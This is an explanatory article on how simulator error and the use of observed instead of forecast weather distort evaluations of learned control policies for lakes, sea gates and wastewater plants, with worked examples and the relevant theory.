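# Evaluating learned control policies for safety-critical infrastructure: simulator error and the use of observed instead of forecast weather

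## Learned controllers, environment models and the gap to the real system

A control policy is a rule that turns the information a controller has about a system into an action, such as setting how far a sluice opens, choosing which power line to switch or adjusting how much air is blown into a treatment tank. Engineers have long written such rules by hand. Researchers now also use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a computer improves a rule by trial and error. They train the policy in an environment model, meaning any model that stands in for the real system, and almost never on the system itself. In most cases they also test it in a model. Studies that find a learned controller prevented flooding have therefore usually shown this only in a model. The value of such a result to an operator depends on how far the model differs from the real installation and on what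 information the controller had during the test.

### One lake, one decision a day

Lake Como in northern Italy makes a convenient example, because Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, published a model of it that is small enough to describe in full. Once a day the controller chooses how much water to release through the dam. The lake level is the *state* of the system and the release is the *action*. Rivers bring in water whatever the controller does, which makes the inflow an *exogenous input*: something that drives the system but that the controller does not influence. Wind, tide and electricity demand are others. The model updates the level by simple bookkeeping:

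new level = old level + (inflow − release) × time step ÷ surface area

The simulator repeats this calculation 24 times per simulated day, using a lake surface area of 145.9 km². With that area, a surplus of 100 cubic metres per second for a day raises the lake by about 6 centimetres.

A *cost* assigns numbers to the outcomes the operator wants to avoid. In this model it combines unmet water demand, wasted releases and a fixed penalty whenever the water level passes an overflow threshold or drops below a starvation threshold, each with an adjustable weight. Salaorni and colleagues write it as a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. A *safety limit* is a bound the state should never cross. The model's maximum level of 1.25 metres can serve as one, and the *safety margin* is the distance between the water level and that limit under the policy.

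The outlet passes more water when the lake is high. The published parameters imply a maximum release of roughly 275 cubic metres per second at a level of 0.35 metres and roughly 480 at 1.25 metres. Above 1.25 metres, the model's minimum and maximum release are equal, so the policy cannot choose how much to release. If a flood brings in more than the outlet can pass, the lake keeps rising. The policy can lower the peak only by releasing water beforehand, which requires some idea of the coming inflow.

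### Why the learning happens in a model

A reinforcement-learning algorithm runs this loop repeatedly. At each step it takes the current state, tries an action, and receives the resulting reward and the next state. It then adjusts the policy towards actions that led to a high total reward over the whole run, called an episode (one year for Lake Como). Many such algorithms can learn from the lake's responses alone, without equations describing it.

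*Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) reports that learning a control policy from scratch takes thousands of interactions, and rules out doing so on the physical station for that reason. At one decision a day, ten thousand decisions on a real lake would take 27 years.

Even with enough time, training on the real system would be unsafe, because the algorithm learns that an action is bad by taking it. For this reason, *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen et al., 2026) ruled out training on the gates between a Danish fjord and the North Sea. The problem is worse for power grids. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) scores a controller by how many time steps a simulated grid survives before a blackout. A half-trained controller routinely causes blackouts, and the simulator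 then starts a new episode, but a live grid can't be reset this way.

### Where environment models come from

Some environment models consist of physics equations. An example is Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to build the *RL2Grid* benchmark on it. The simulator follows the equations of alternating-current power flow, limits the load each line can carry before it overheats, and restricts how quickly a generator can change its output. These equations should still hold in conditions that nobody has recorded. However, they don't capture anything the modeller left out, and a wrong parameter makes them wrong in all conditions.

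Many plants have no such simulator. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) relies on logged data from a drinking-water plant because no high-fidelity model was available and there was no money to commission one. In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) built a simulator from logged data by fitting a neural network to two years of records from the Avedøre wastewater plant (906,815 time steps, with 43% of the values missing). Their model separates the process state (ammonium, nitrate, oxygen and so on) from the operator's controls and from exogenous inputs such as the incoming flow. Given a control plan, it predicts the plant's response up to 1,000 steps ahead.

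A *rollout* is a simulated run in which each of the model's predictions becomes the starting state for the next. Simethy and colleagues note that models fitted to predict a single step often deteriorate in long rollouts, because each error carries into the next prediction. Logs record only the outcomes of what operators did, so no amount of fitting can make up for the missing data on other actions a learned policy may take. *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) describes a flood-control system in which one network, trained on historical data, predicts the water levels that follow from a schedule of gate and pump settings. A second network learns to produce schedules with good predicted levels, so any error in the first network affects what the second learns.

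A detailed physics model can also be too slow to run for thousands of episodes, in which case a fast learned approximation, a *surrogate*, replaces it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized hydraulic neural operators turbocharging sewer digital twins*, trained one on solutions of the Saint-Venant equations, which describe water moving through a pipe or channel. For a sewer network of 485 pipes in Hong Kong, it cut the simulation time from 7,720.9 seconds to 0.403. The normalised average error in water depth was 0.32%, in an idealised case where the depth at every manhole was available. This error is relative to the slower solver and doesn't measure how well the solver matches the water in the sewers. A surrogate reproduces the solver's errors and adds its own.

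Both Lin and colleagues and Simethy and colleagues use the term *digital twin*, which means an environment model of one particular installation, kept up to date with measurements from it. The term describes how people use a model and does not guarantee that the model is accurate.

### The sim-to-real gap and its sources

The *sim-to-real gap* of a policy is its score in the environment model minus its score on the real system. If higher scores are better, a positive gap means that the model overestimated the policy's performance.

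Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call almost the same quantity the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for the difference between the model and the world. A model can be wrong without producing a performance gap, because its errors may not affect a given policy or may cancel out in the score. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can transfer well from an imperfect simulator if it is robust to the differences. They also take the absolute value of the performance gap, which suits a robot arm better than a flood gate because it hides whether the real system performs better or worse than predicted. A gate that performs better than predicted means some missed efficiency, while one that performs worse may flood a town. There is reason to expect worse performance, because training searches for high scores and, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn,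 policies can score very well simply by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies.

For infrastructure, the gap between simulated and real performance comes mainly from wrong dynamics, wrong information about the future, imperfect sensors and actuators, and situations missing from the test set.

If a model's dynamics are wrong, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state in the model than in reality. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) calls this the next-state gap. The Lake Como model, for instance, ignores evaporation unless the user supplies evaporation rates. A model that was once accurate can also become inaccurate as the real system changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), which deals with particle accelerators, separates simulator error from drift in the real machine and notes that either can cause dangerous behaviour in safety-critical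 settings. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a direct check for robots, which is to replay identical commands in the simulator and on the hardware and compare the responses. Applying this check to floods would mean recreating one on the real system, which few operators would do.

A test gives the policy information it will not have in service if it supplies the next day's observed rainfall instead of a forecast. The robotics literature offers little help with this problem. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and none of these categories covers forecasts. Reservoir control often depends on weather forecasts, which are rarely needed to control a robot hand.

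Sensors and actuators are a more familiar source of simulator error. Waves can disturb a level gauge's readings, and a gate can stick or move late. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robotic grasping, lists noisy observations and simplified motor behaviour among the main discrepancies it found. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the simulated gauge, but Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, caution that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real operating conditions.

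The fourth source is the limited number of years on record, which would remain a problem even if the model were perfect. Salaorni and colleagues had 65 years of Lake Como records, from 1946 to 2010, and used the first 52 for training and the last 13 for testing. If the years are independent, there is about a 77% chance that the test years contain no flood of a size that occurs once in 50 years on average. There is about a 27% chance that the full record contains none.

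In those 13 years the learned policy avoided overflows much better than four simple rules, which released a random amount, a fixed medium amount, the maximum, or an amount based on past demand. This is a real but modest result, because none of the rules took the lake level into account. Salaorni and colleagues say that strong performance in their test problems does not guarantee the same in deployment. Alderson and Doyle (2010) wrote more generally, in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, that simulation tools had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything", provided the conditions were idealised enough. Exact dynamics, a known future, clean sensors and a quiet test period are all idealisations of this kind, and a single evaluation can contain all of them.

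### Observed weather, forecasts and hindcasts

*Observed weather* is the weather that occurred, which people know only afterwards. An *issued forecast* is the forecast as it stood at the moment of decision, errors included. Its *lead time* is the interval between its issue and the moment it describes. The Danish gate operators, for example, can use a new forecast every six hours, each valid for three days, so the lead times run up to 72 hours. A *hindcast* is a forecast for a past date that a fixed version of a forecasting system produces later, using only what was known at that date. A hindcast for a day in 1993 can therefore miss a storm that appears in the rain record for that day.

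A test can reasonably give the policy the observed lake level and the rainfall so far, since a real controller would also have these measurements, subject to sensor error. It can also replay recorded inflow to simulate the lake. But the test becomes unrealistic if it shows the policy recorded inflow from later in the simulation, because a real controller can't observe future inflow.

The Lake Como policy receives the level, a moving average of past demand and the time of year. It receives no future inflow, so its score does not benefit from knowing that inflow in advance, but it also cannot prepare for a particular storm. If a researcher added the next three days of inflow from the historical record, the test would become a *perfect-foresight evaluation*, in which the controller receives the observed future as if it were a forecast. This would take only a few lines of code, and readers could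 not detect the change from the score alone.

Simethy and colleagues define their task so that all future inputs are known, including the exogenous ones. This makes sense for testing a simulator because it keeps forecast error out of the measurement of the model's own error. But a policy evaluated this way would have information about the future that no operator can have.

### Averages and limits

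Most scores are averages or totals, whereas a safety limit applies at every moment. Marchesini and colleagues write that constraints that must hold at every moment describe a power grid's safety rules better than constraints on an accumulated total, though the latter are often easier to fit into existing learning algorithms. The Lake Como cost function, for example, adds unmet water demand to an overflow penalty that is the same for a centimetre as for a metre, so a policy can in principle score better by allowing an occasional flood to improve the water supply.

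Model error also affects claims about average performance differently from claims about a limit. Suppose a policy's highest simulated lake level over the 13 test years is 1.20 metres, 5 centimetres below the limit, and on the worst day the real inflow exceeds the modelled one by 100 cubic metres per second. The lake rises 6 centimetres further and crosses the limit. The claim that the lake never passes 1.25 metres would then be false, even though a report of good average performance would still be true, because one day hardly changes an average over some 4,700 days. Mathematical bounds exist on how far a given model error may shift an average score, but a claim about a limit depends on the worst moment, and records tend to be sparsest for such moments.

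Alderson and Doyle define a property of a system as robust only with respect to a stated set of perturbations. Without that set, "robustness" has no definite meaning. A claim that a policy keeps the lake below its limit is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the inflows, sensor faults and forecast errors under which it holds.

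## A worked case: the sea gates of Ringkøbing Fjord

Ringkøbing Fjord is a shallow basin on the Danish west coast, 290 square kilometres in area and at most 5 metres deep. A dam with 14 gates at Hvide Sande separates it from the North Sea. Operators open the gates to drain the fjord when streams have filled it and to let seawater in after dry spells. They make these decisions themselves, following guidelines that leave them some discretion. In April 2026, Kristjansen and colleagues published a study of a learned policy for these gates. They describe their method in enough detail for a reader to trace where each result comes from.

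The Danish Coastal Authority runs the gates, and its informal specification yields three safety requirements:

- The fjord must stay between 0.00 and 0.25 metres on the Danish height reference, DVR90. Higher water floods property, and lower water dries out nesting sites.
- Seawater may enter only when the wind exceeds 8 metres per second, so that it mixes properly with the fjord water. One gate may stay open in weaker wind for the sake of migrating fish.
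- The gates must stay shut when the two water levels differ by more than 1 metre, because the force could damage them permanently.

The authority also wants fish to pass freely, boats to reach the nearby lock without a cross-current, and the gates to move as rarely as possible.

### The fjord model and the learning

The environment model has a single water level for the whole fjord. Water passes through the gates according to a formula that the Coastal Authority itself uses as a coarse estimate:

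flow = K × A × √(difference in level)

Here A is the area of the opening through which water passes, and K is a constant, 3.8 for water coming in and 3.5 for water going out. Because of the square root, quadrupling the difference in level only doubles the flow. The model adds the inflow from streams and updates the level in the same way as the Lake Como model. Kristjansen and colleagues set the stream inflow to its historical average for the calendar month, which ranges from about 2,280 cubic metres per minute in August to 5,160 in January.

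Every ten minutes the policy chooses to open no gates, one gate or all 14, the settings that operators use most. It makes 432 such decisions in three days, each based on the two water levels, the wind speed, the direction of flow and whether a boat is coming. A modelling tool called UPPAAL Stratego learns the policy by Q-learning, which estimates the total future penalty of each action in each state, and produces a decision tree. The wind rule and the 1-metre rule are fixed parts of the model, so the policy cannot break them and only has to learn how to keep the fjord's water level inside the band.

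The incentive comes from the cost function, which adds 1,000,000 for each minute outside the band, 20 for each change of gate setting, and 1 for each minute of blocked fish migration. It also adds a small penalty for boats that grows with the square of their waiting time. One minute outside the band therefore adds as much as 50,000 gate changes.

Kristjansen and colleagues propose to put the forecast into the environment model, as the sea level and wind of the next three days, and to learn a policy for those days alone. They do not make the forecast an input to the policy because they judged that a policy able to respond to every possible forecast would be too large to learn. When a new forecast arrives six hours later, learning starts again, and the old policy stays in use until the new one is ready. If the forecast sea level stays high on the second day, training favors policies that drain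 the fjord on the first.

Training one policy takes 6,000 episodes of three days each, or about 49 years of simulated gate operation, which an ordinary computer completed in about an hour. Every episode repeats the same three days of sea and wind.

### Results for three periods

Kristjansen and colleagues chose three periods of three days from 2018. One, in November, has ordinary tides. In the other two, the sea stays below or above the fjord's safe band for more than 24 hours. For each period they learned three policies, kept the best one and compared it with a baseline rule that they had written with the Coastal Authority from the Authority's guidelines. The baseline receives the current water levels and wind but no forecast.

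| Period | Policy | Time in safe band | Gate operations | Lowest level (m) | Highest level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Baseline | 63.2% | 26.15 | −0.001 | 0.073 |
| Normal | Learned | 100% | 40.30 | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Low sea | Baseline | 82.03% | 36.14 | −0.002 | 0.147 |
| Low sea | Learned | 100% | 37.36 | 0.035 | 0.147 |
| High sea | Baseline | 76.9% | 26.42 | 0.055 | 0.270 |
| High sea | Learned | 100% | 32.43 | 0.060 | 0.172 |

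The two were close on the other requirements. Both let fish pass for at least 95% of the time that conditions allowed, and the longest wait for a boat averaged about nine minutes under each. The learned policy moved the gates 54% more often in the normal period, 23% more often in the high-sea period and 3% more often in the low-sea period.

The percentages and averages come from 100 simulations per setting, which differ only in when boats arrive. Kristjansen and colleagues had no record of boat arrivals, so they drew them at random, one every eight hours on average. The sea and the wind were identical in all 100 runs, so the score of 100% is based on only nine days of weather.

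In the normal period, the baseline spent more than 26 of the 72 hours outside the band, but the water was never more than about 1 millimetre too low. The baseline's rule explains most of this. When water can flow out to sea, it opens all the gates as long as the fjord is above 0.00 metres, which is the safety limit. It drains the fjord to that limit, overshoots slightly and shuts the gates. At the model's November inflow, the streams then take more than an hour to raise the level by 1 millimetre.

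Something similar probably happened at the upper limit, where the baseline's worst excess was 2 centimetres. The rule admits seawater until the fjord reaches 25 centimetres, after which the streams keep adding water that cannot drain into a higher sea. A version that stopped draining at 1 centimetre and stopped filling at 20 centimetres might well have stayed inside the band in all three periods. The study did not test such a version, so the table does not separate how much of the learned policy's lead comes from learning, from foresight and from a baseline with no safety margin. The baseline is also not a record of what the operators did on those days. Kristjansen and colleagues note that operators handle the gates somewhat differently, and they wrote the rule to remove that variation.

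### The weight on safety

Learning one policy per period does not show how reliably the method finds a good one, so Kristjansen and colleagues ran a second experiment. They tried six penalties for a minute outside the band, from 10 to 1,000,000, increasing tenfold each time. At the lowest, two minutes outside the band carried no greater penalty than one gate change. They learned 50 policies for each combination of penalty and period, 900 in all.

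The worst of these policies left the band by millimetres for about 0.55% of the time, or some 24 minutes in three days. Almost all violations occurred at weights below 1,000, the value the study suggests for future work. At higher weights, boats waited longer, in the worst cases more than 40 minutes, and the gates stayed shut more often when fish could have passed. Higher weights reduced the number of gate operations in the normal period, but there was no clear pattern in the other two periods. Kristjansen and colleagues call the choice of weights a political matter because it determines how much inconvenience to boats or fish the owner will accept.

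This is decent evidence that the learning is stable, but it doesn't measure the effects of model error or weather, because all 900 policies ran on the same three periods in the same fjord model.

### What stood in for the forecast

Kristjansen and colleagues used sea level and wind measurements from 2018 in place of issued forecasts. During learning, they added a new random error at each ten-minute update, of up to ±0.5 centimetres for the sea level and ±0.5 metres per second for the wind. They added no error during scoring.

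Each policy was therefore trained on a near-exact copy of the weather it was then tested on, in the same environment model. This is very close to a perfect-foresight evaluation, even though the policy never receives the future as an input. The scores also don't reflect the six-hourly relearning that would have let a real system recover from a bad forecast, because each period used a single policy throughout.

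Forecasts for this stretch of coast are far less accurate than half a centimetre. Nielsen (2003), in *Verifikation af vandstandsprognoser*, compared the Danish Meteorological Institute's (DMI) sea-level forecasts for Hvide Sande in 2002 with the gauge readings. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 14 centimetres over lead times of up to 48 hours. At four other gauges on the same coast, from Thyborøn to Esbjerg, it was 14 to 17 centimetres. The average error at Hvide Sande was about 1 centimetre, so the forecasts were too high about as much as they were too low. The year's ten highest waters, however, exceeded the forecast by 26 centimetres on average.

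The training noise was spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 centimetres, which gives a root mean square of about 0.29 centimetres. The forecast errors of 2002 were nearly fifty times as large. According to Nielsen, the gauges recorded the sea level to a precision of 1 centimetre, so the noise was about the size of the error from rounding a measurement. Real errors can also persist in one direction for hours, which fresh noise every ten minutes does not reproduce.

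Those figures are old, and DMI has since changed its ocean model. They also describe the model's raw output, whereas the forecasts that DMI's duty staff received included a correction based on the latest gauge reading, which should have helped most in the first hours. But the 26 centimetres may understate the difficulty for a gate operator. According to DMI's *Storm surge verification*, the peak error compares only the heights of the predicted and observed maximum, whose times may differ by several hours. A timing error of a few hours can determine whether the gates have time to drain the fjord before the sea rises.

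More recent evidence is indirect but supports the same conclusion. *DEN-SURGE* (Su, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs Danish sea levels from 1961 to 2024. For the group of gauges that includes Hvide Sande, the ocean model's root-mean-square error during high-water events was 23.3 centimetres, and its levels were on average 5.6 centimetres too low. Up to 2018, the model's wind and air pressure came from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made after the event, so most of the error did not come from wrong weather forecasts. In the storm of January 2005, the model reached 245 centimetres at Thyborøn, where the gauge recorded 297. A machine-learned correction reduced the group's error to 9.0 centimetres on events not used to train it, which is still about thirty times the noise in the gate study.

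An error of 14 centimetres in the sea level affects the fjord indirectly, by changing how much water the gates can pass. Suppose the forecast has the sea 20 centimetres below the fjord, a good moment to drain. By the flow formula, the outflow falls by a little over 1% if the sea is 0.5 centimetres higher than forecast, and by 45% if it is 14 centimetres higher. If it is 26 centimetres higher, the sea is above the fjord and no water drains. The policy would read the true sea level from its sensor and could keep the gates shut, but the drainage assumed in training would not occur.

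The wind rule has the same weakness. If the forecast is 8.5 metres per second and the wind reaches only 7.5, the policy cannot open all the gates to refill the fjord. This forecast error of 1 metre per second is twice the largest in training.

DMI has worked on a better description of the uncertainty. *DKSS-EPS 2020* (Nielsen, 2020) describes a trial system that ran 19 sea-level forecasts in parallel, up to 51 hours ahead. Eighteen of them used weather from an ensemble of slightly different forecasts. The differences between the 19 sea-level forecasts would have been a more realistic basis for the noise added in training than a fixed half-centimetre. The system has been inactive since June 2024.

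### The margins against the errors in the model

In the table, the water level under the learned policy comes closest to a limit in the low-sea period, when it stays at least 3.5 centimetres above the bottom of the band. It comes closest to the top in the high-sea period, with 7.8 centimetres to spare. Whether these margins are wide enough depends on how large the fjord model's errors can be.

January's average stream inflow of 5,160 cubic metres per minute comes to 7.4 million cubic metres a day. Spread over the fjord's 290 square kilometres, this raises the water level by about 2.6 centimetres a day when the gates are shut. The model includes that rise. If the streams carry twice their average, the fjord rises by a further 2.6 centimetres a day that the model leaves out, and a high sea can prevent the operators from draining it. One such day would use up a third of the 7.8-centimetre margin,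 and one day at four times the average would use up nearly all of it.

Kristjansen and colleagues say that monthly averages suit normal conditions but leave out extreme rain and the melting of deep snow, which fill the fjord quickly. The averages would fit summer storms particularly badly, because the model's inflow is lowest in July and August. A new flood-warning system for Danish lakes and rivers may offer a remedy. DMI launched it in 2025, and it proved useful within weeks, during extreme rain that July, according to *Flood warning system in place in Denmark* (2025), a notice from the Swedish meteorological institute, SMHI.

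Runoff threatens the upper margin, but the model's flat water surface puts both margins at risk. Strong wind pushes water towards one end of the fjord, and Kristjansen and colleagues state that sensor readings may then differ by 70 centimetres, which is 20 times the smallest margin and almost three times the width of the safe band. On such a day the fjord cannot be inside the band at both ends, whatever the gates do, and a claim that the level is safe means little unless it specifies the gauge. This problem arises at important moments, because the policy may open all the gates to seawater only in wind above 8 metres per second, and the storms that raise the North Sea also bring strong wind. An earlier model of the same fjord, which the study cites, modelled the water level well when the wind was not strong.

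The size of the model's error on an ordinary day is unknown. Kristjansen and colleagues use the measured fjord level only to start each simulation and do not report how simulated and measured levels compare after that. The Coastal Authority itself calls the formula for the gate flow a coarse estimate, and a 10% error in its constant K changes every calculated flow by 10%.

A real installation would have some protection that the calculations above leave out. The policy would receive a reading of the fjord level every ten minutes, and each relearning would start from the measured level, so errors would not build up unnoticed for three days. If the fjord were filling too fast, the gauge would show it within hours. This feedback does little during a day of high sea, when the gates cannot act on it and the policy depends on having drained enough water beforehand.

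### What the study supports

The case for feasibility is sound. Learning one policy takes an hour, so even three learned in succession would be ready well before the next forecast. The ten-minute control interval leaves plenty of time to consult a decision tree. This conclusion does not depend on the accuracy of the fjord model or the forecast, although a more detailed model might slow the learning.

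The ranking also holds within this model, where the coming weather is known almost exactly. The learned policies kept the water between 0.00 and 0.25 metres in three quite different periods and the guideline-based rule did not, but the learned policies caused extra wear on the gates. The results make the method worth testing further for the actual fjord. They do not give a probability that the real water level will stay in that range, and the margins are too small compared with the known errors to substitute for one.

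Kristjansen and colleagues claim only that their approach is promising, and they list what it needs before it can affect the real system. They want finer control than three gate settings, a better-founded choice of weights, and a shield, which is a separate check that blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. They also want to model salinity explicitly, replace the flat surface with levels for different parts of the fjord, and connect a proper model of the streams. Forecast error is not on the list, although they say plainly that their experiments used observed weather instead of a forecast.

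## How errors in the environment model distort a policy's score

The effect of an error in the environment model on a policy's score depends on how long the simulation runs, whether the model's data include the kinds of action the policy takes, and how extensively the training algorithm has searched for a high score. The same model can give a nearly correct score for one policy and a badly wrong one for another.

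### Errors that accumulate over a run

The main theoretical result on accumulation is the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. It concerns a single policy running on two systems, here the environment model and the real installation. If the systems differ only slightly at each step, the lemma limits how far the two scores can differ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it in this form:

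difference in score ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T ÷ (2 × (1 − γ)²)

- γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its value. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The same number serves as a rough count of the steps that matter, called the effective horizon.
- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward in any state.
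- ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities. For each state, one adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the real ones. Probability that the model puts in the wrong place counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it turns up.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are exact and ε_T is 0.01. Scores then run from 0 to 100, and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0002 = 49.5. A model that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step could therefore give a policy a score that is wrong by about half the possible range. Some papers instead measure error by the total variation distance, which is half of ε_T, so the 2 in the formula disappears. An error of 0.01 on that measure gives a bound of 99, which is almost the full range of scores.

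An error of 0.01 in the rewards would add only 1 point. The transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon because a wrong transition can affect every later step, while a wrong reward affects only one.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma's error bound is larger than necessary. The usual proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the real system still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of that share. In the example, at least 61% remains after 100 steps and at least 11% after 432 steps, or three days at ten minutes per step. The bound on the error in the score falls from 49.5 to 33.1.

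Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound can be lower. In their case, one system stays in a good state forever and earns a reward of 1 at each step. The other is identical except for a 0.5% chance per step of dropping into a permanent state that earns nothing. If the real installation can fail this way and the model omits the failure, the model gives a score of 100 when the true score is 66.9. A real gate that can jam open, simulated by a model in which gates never jam, is close to this case.

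The same reasoning applies to runs of fixed length. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on scoring the plans of machine-learning agents, shows that after H steps the error in the probability of any final outcome is at most H times the one-step error, or 1 if that is smaller. With 432 steps, a one-step error of 0.23% raises this limit to about 1, which makes it useless.

Hydraulic models usually predict a single next level instead of a set of probabilities, so their errors are easier to describe as drift. Suppose a model leaves out a small inflow that raises the water by 0.1 millimetres every ten minutes. After 432 ten-minute steps, its level is 4.3 centimetres too low, which is more than the smaller of the two margins in the fjord study. Independent random errors of the same typical size would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 2 millimetres. A gauge that reads to the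 nearest centimetre could not reveal such a bias in any single step, so a model that drifts can still pass a one-step test.

Drift matters less when the policy can correct it from live measurements, as at the fjord. If the policy releases enough extra water to remove a tenth of any excess at each step, the trickle never raises the level by more than 1 millimetre. The simulation lemma applies to such policies, but its bound is no tighter for them because it must also hold where correction is impossible. For a tank or lake with spare outlet capacity, the bound is far too loose. Feedback helps much less when the outlets are full, the gauge is wrong or a failure is permanent.

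Measured errors also tend to grow more slowly than the bounds allow. Simethy and colleagues ran their model of the Avedøre wastewater plant over horizons from 100 to 1,000 steps, using the recorded controls and inflows. Its root-mean-square error rose by 33%, from 0.496 at the shortest horizon to 0.661 at the longest. Removing either of two components meant to keep long rollouts stable made almost no difference at 100 steps but increased the error by 11 to 12% at 1,000.

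These results may be somewhat too favorable. Simethy and colleagues tested only on periods in which every measurement was present for all 1,000 steps, which left 11,839 of 270,532 candidate periods (4.4%). They note that gaps in the data are related to the phases of the treatment process, so the remaining periods may not represent the plant's normal operation.

### Actions that operators never took

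All of those tests used control settings that the plant had applied, so they do not show whether the model is accurate for other settings that a learned policy may choose.

Simethy and colleagues also ran what-if tests on two recorded periods. They changed the oxygen setpoint, which is the aeration system's target concentration, and kept the inflow and other outside conditions as recorded. The table gives the resulting change in predicted ammonium, the main pollutant the plant has to keep low.

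| Recorded period | Change in oxygen setpoint (mg/L) | Ammonium after 300 steps | Ammonium after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid ammonium change | +0.2 | +1.38 | +0.88 |
| Rapid ammonium change | −0.2 | −1.07 | −1.87 |
| Strong oxygen cycling | +0.2 | +0.53 | +1.41 |
| Strong oxygen cycling | −0.2 | −1.73 | −2.33 |

Bacteria in the tank need oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrate, so more oxygen should normally mean less ammonium. The model predicts the opposite in every row. Simethy and colleagues note that the plant alternates between phases with and without aeration, and that a change in oxygen can shift the balance between several biological processes. They advise against reading the result as a general rule about aeration. Because the model learned from records rather than experiments, they describe its what-if responses as learned associations that aren't guaranteed to be causal.

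The way the plant was run in the past could produce the same pattern. Its control system responds to measured ammonium, among other things. If it supplies more oxygen when a heavy load arrives, the logs will show high oxygen together with high ammonium. Statisticians call this *confounding*: a third factor, here the load, influences both the action and the outcome. Simethy and colleagues did not test whether it explains their table, but simple arithmetic shows how it can reverse a sign. Suppose that, in suitable units, the plant obeys

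ammonium = load − 0.5 × oxygen

and that operators have always set oxygen equal to the load. In the logs, ammonium is then exactly 0.5 × oxygen. A model fitted to those two columns predicts the past perfectly, and it implies that one more unit of oxygen adds 0.5 units of ammonium. In reality, if the load stays the same, one more unit removes 0.5.

Longer records of the same practice would not correct the mistake. Measuring the load may not help either. If operators follow their rule exactly, load and oxygen always move together, and no fitting method can separate their effects. The data must include times when oxygen changed for reasons unrelated to the load.

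The error matters when someone uses the model to choose between plans. Simethy and colleagues used it to rank eight control plans for one recorded period by a weighted score. Average ammonium counted for 40% of the score, high values of nitrous oxide for 25%, oxygen outside its intended range for 20% and departure from the recorded plan for 15%. All three plans that only lowered the oxygen setpoint or closed the air valve slightly ranked above the recorded plan, and all three that did the reverse ranked below it. If the true response at this plant has the usual sign, the ranking would lead an operator to cut aeration when the ammonium load requires more.

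The top-ranked plan smoothed out abrupt changes in the setpoint. The model predicted that it would reduce average ammonium from 0.676 to 0.176, but it departed from recorded practice almost three times as far as any other plan. The plan with the largest predicted improvement was therefore the one with the least support in the logs. Simethy and colleagues present the ranking only as a way to choose plans for closer review by an operator, which is a reasonable use. Reinforcement learning in the same model would go from one trial to the next without such a review.

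Confounding can also make a policy look worse than it is. At the Lisbon pumping station in *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station*, the existing rule kept the water in a tank within about 10% of 6 metres. A higher level saves electricity because the pumps lift the water a shorter distance, but an alarm sounds at 7.2 metres and the tank overflows at 8. Under the existing rule, the water would rise well above its usual range mainly when a surge arrived faster than the pumps could remove it. An energy-saving policy would keep the water high on dry days, but such cases would be rare even in the station's logs, which cover almost four years and 470,962 observations. A model fitted to these logs might associate high levels with fast-rising water and so overstate the policy's risk of overflow.

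*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this problem. This version measures the model's error only on the kind of data used to fit the model, then adds a term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, so the guarantee weakens as the two policies diverge.

### Searching for a high score

Choosing the policy with the best simulated score introduces a further error, even if the model's errors are pure chance. Suppose that n policies are equally good. Each simulated score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Any one score is unbiased, but the policy with the highest score is the one with the largest error. If Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x standard deviations, the probability that all n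 are below it is Φ(x)ⁿ. The mean of that distribution is the expected overstatement of the winning score:

| Policies compared | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. Even keeping the best of three, as the fjord study did, inflates the winning score by most of a standard deviation if the candidates are equally good and their scores contain this kind of noise. Real differences between the policies reduce the effect, because a high score then partly reflects a better policy. If the true scores are also normally distributed, with the same spread as the errors, each value in the table falls by about 29%.

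Scoring the winner again on new random draws removes the bias caused by chance errors of this kind, because the new errors are independent of the choice of winner. Even without rescoring, the overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates and is still below 5σ for the best of a million.

A systematic error in the model affects every run, so scoring a policy a second time in the same model repeats the mistake. For example, if the model lets a sluice drain water 10% too fast, policies that wait until the last moment to drain will look safer than they are. A learning algorithm also isn't limited to a fixed list of policies, so it can move further and further into the conditions where the model is wrong.

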